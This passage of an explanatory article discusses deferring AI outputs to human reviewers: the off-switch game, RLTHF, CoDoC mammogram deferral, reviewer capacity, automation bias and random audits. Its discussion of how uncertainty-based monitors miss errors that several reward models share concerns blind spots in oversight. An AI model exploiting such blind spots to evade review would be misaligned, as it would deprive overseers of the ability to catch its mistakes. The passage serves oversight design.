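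σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with u. A correction is any decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. If approval does not depend on u, the slope is zero and asking can only lose value. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a penalty for communicating.

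The system calculates all these gains from its own beliefs. If it is certain of u, it calculates no benefit from asking anyone who might make a mistake, even if its certainty is misplaced. Exaggerating its uncertainty is a poor remedy because it makes the system less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty was accurate, and inflating that uncertainty lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose from.

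The calculation also requires a score of zero to mean "as good as abstaining". Reward models trained on comparisons do not meet this requirement, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. The reviewer can instead choose between the top two candidates, with u defined as the difference between their rewards.

### Choosing which comparisons people label

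No published study appears to have used a reward model's uncertainty to send individual outputs to people at inference time. Xu and colleagues sent uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 and mention human annotators only as a direction for future work. *RewardUQ* cites lower annotation costs as a benefit of uncertainty estimates, but those savings come from choosing which comparisons people should label for training.

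In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a version of that idea using score gaps instead of an explicit uncertainty estimate. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison in a preference dataset, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they took the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred and subtracted its score for the one GPT-4o rejected. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right. If the gap was strongly negative, they reversed the label without human review. Humans labelled the pairs just above that range, where the reward model disagreed less strongly with GPT-4o. The researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

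With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, a set of assistant conversations, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On the TL;DR summaries, labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. On HH-RLHF, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, and on TL;DR it was 5.3 times as large.

Choosing the right pairs accounts for only part of this. When retraining, the researchers also repeated each human label several times and discarded GPT-4o's more doubtful labels. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline kept GPT-4o's labels for all the remaining pairs, so the full method's advantage over it seems to reflect both better selection and cleaner data.

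A label collected for training can improve the scores of many later answers, but a review at inference time corrects only one. A share of 6% might therefore be enough for training but far too little for reviewing a system's answers.

### Deferring to clinicians

The evidence on deferring individual cases is better in medicine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model's verdict or a clinician's. The score reflects a classifier's confidence in a diagnosis, not reward uncertainty, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

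To train CoDoC, a developer needs three facts about each past case: the model's confidence score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis. CoDoC uses them to estimate where the clinician does better than the model. Take a range of scores in which the model would clear the patient. Deferring there finds some cancers that the model would miss, but it also recalls some healthy patients. If w is the weight on finding cancers, CoDoC should defer when

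w × (share of all cancers that fall in this range and the clinician would catch) > (1 − w) × (share of all healthy patients who fall in this range and the clinician would recall).

When w is 0.5, CoDoC defers if the two shares are 2% and 0.5% and keeps the model's verdict if they are 0.1% and 1%. It can therefore keep the model's verdict on an uncertain case if clinicians would do no better. CoDoC also smooths the estimated shares across neighbouring scores, which helped when there were few past cases to learn from.

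The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Normally two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
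| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to two readers cut their workload by two thirds and false alarms by about a fifth, with no loss in cancers detected. The abstract puts the reduction in false alarms at 25%, slightly more than the rounded figures support. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the single-reader version as more accurate than ordinary double reading. It produced slightly fewer false alarms but would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

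In a second test, on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial models but did not help the two most accurate ones. The researchers then tested whether a better rule could help those two by letting CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, fitted directly to the test data. It still barely improved on the models alone. Deferral based on confidence scores helps only if the scores indicate which cases clinicians judge better than the model.

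Other medical studies report large reductions in human review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared deferral with and without an uncertainty estimate. For diagnosing fluid around the lungs, using the estimate reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later described a system for staging liver disease that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

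CoDoC's results come from simulated workflows that used stored verdicts from clinicians reading ordinary caseloads. Those verdicts cannot show whether clinicians might become more careful or more tired if they received only deferred cases.

### Limited reviewer time

With unlimited reviewers, a developer could defer whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of a review, similar to Chow's rule for abstention. In practice, the number of reviewers limits how many answers can be deferred. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers a day, and ten reviewers each work six hours a day at three minutes per answer. They can review 1,200 answers, or 12%. The system should send them the 12% where the expected gain from review is largest, using a cut-off based on recent traffic. Reviewing one answer then means giving up the benefit of reviewing the next one in the queue.

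A fixed cut-off on the uncertainty score can overwhelm the reviewers. If users start asking less familiar questions and the share of answers above the cut-off rises to 25%, the backlog grows by 1,300 answers a day. Sending reviewers a fixed share of answers keeps their workload steady, but more doubtful answers then go out unreviewed, so this method cannot guarantee an error rate. A developer can combine the two by sending the most uncertain 12% to reviewers and abstaining on any other answer that fails a calibrated threshold.

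The most doubtful answers are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, proposed ranking answers by

(risk of error × ease of repair × severity) / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors, and there was time to review 144.

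| How the system chose the 144 answers | Wrong answers reviewed | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72 | 32 |
| Highest risk of error | 142 | 43 |
| Highest review value | 144 | 102 |

The two rankings found almost the same number of errors, but the second favoured those with a clear correction, such as a wrong figure that the reviewer could check against a table. No people took part in the test, and fixed rules decided which errors were repairable. Both these rules and the second ranking depended on the type of error, so the test was favourable to the method.

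The ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because these tended to be harder to repair. In the run for which Park and colleagues give a breakdown, reviewers saw none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Their measure gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer. If reviewers can block an answer they cannot fix, ranking by risk looks much better, and a developer might reasonably replace ease of repair with the chance that the reviewer will recognise the error.

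### When flagged cases are hard for people too

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels e-commerce data by sending each item to a model that answers directly, a reasoning model or a person. It sent 21.7% of 1,405 test items to people. The two models were right on only 40% and 34% of those items, compared with 75% to 80% of the rest. Even a perfect choice between the two models would have reached only 79.1% accuracy overall, so the system could exceed that only by using people. However, the models' low accuracy on the items sent to people does not show that people find them easy.

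Human raters also disagreed more on the pairs where Jung and colleagues' three judges abstained. If we treat disagreement with the majority as error, a single reviewer's error rate is about 18.5% on those pairs, compared with 10% on the rest. In the example with values of +2 and −2, the higher error rate reduces the gain of review from 0.60 to 0.43. At an error rate of 35%, the gain would be only 0.10, and even a small reviewing cost could outweigh it.

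A developer should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on flagged cases, not on ordinary ones. Using several reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. Three reviewers who are each wrong 35% of the time then produce a wrong majority 28% of the time, at three times the cost. If reviewers disagree because the prompt is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant may be better.

### When reviewers trust the model too much

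Reviewers can also accept the model's judgement without checking it properly. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a paper on reviewing image annotations, describes this automation bias as a well-documented problem in which people rely too heavily on outputs marked as reliable and stop inspecting anything without a warning. The study of liver disease notes that showing radiologists a model's result can bias them, but that senior radiologists may prefer their own judgement.

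The effect on the earlier example is simple to calculate. If a reviewer approves the proposed answer without checking it a fraction t of the time, the gain from review is

(1 − t) × (0.8 − 2e).

With t = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the gain falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the cost of the review may stay almost the same. A developer can't detect the problem from approval rates alone, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be seeing good answers. The developer can hide the model's score until the reviewer has given a verdict, and occasionally add answers with known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. The direct evidence here comes from images, and the effect may differ in size when people review text chosen by a reward model.

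### Random audits of unflagged answers

Improving the reviewers does not help with answers that are never sent to them. Answer C in the earlier example, which all five reward models overrated, would be near the bottom of any queue ranked by disagreement. Raising the share of traffic reviewed from 12% to 30% would probably still miss it. The error rate among flagged answers is also a poor guide to the error rate among unflagged ones. If 40% of flagged answers are wrong, the rate among unflagged answers could be 1% or 10%.

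A random audit measures that rate directly, because every unflagged answer has a known chance of review, regardless of how confident the reward models are. Suppose the team spends 1,000 of its 1,200 daily reviews on flagged answers and 200 on a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged ones. If six of the 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 100 to 580 wrong answers reaching users unreviewed each day.

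The audit removes only the six errors it finds. Its main benefit is that developers learn what the uncertainty estimate misses, so they can retrain the reward model or add a specific check. However, the audit takes the place of reviewing 200 flagged answers. If 15% of those are wrong, 30 errors get through in exchange for the six found, so the audit is worthwhile only if developers use what they learn from it.

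Rare errors can take days of sampling to find. If a mistake affects one in 500 unflagged answers, a daily sample of 200 has a 33% chance of including it on the first day and a 94% chance within a week. A developer who suspects a particular weakness, such as a preference for long lists, can sample more of the answers likely to show it, then reweight the sample when estimating the overall error rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) formalizes this design for evaluation studies. A language model rates every case and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of case where the model's ratings are harder to predict.

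Audit labels can also correct an automated estimate of quality. Suppose the audits show that an automated judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it approves 84% of all unflagged answers, the share that are good is

(0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 90%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that this kind of correction needs a human-labelled sample. The two approval rates must come from answers like those being judged, so labels from the flagged queue would give the wrong result. Both papers are about measuring quality, and neither tests how quickly random audits find an error that several reward models share.
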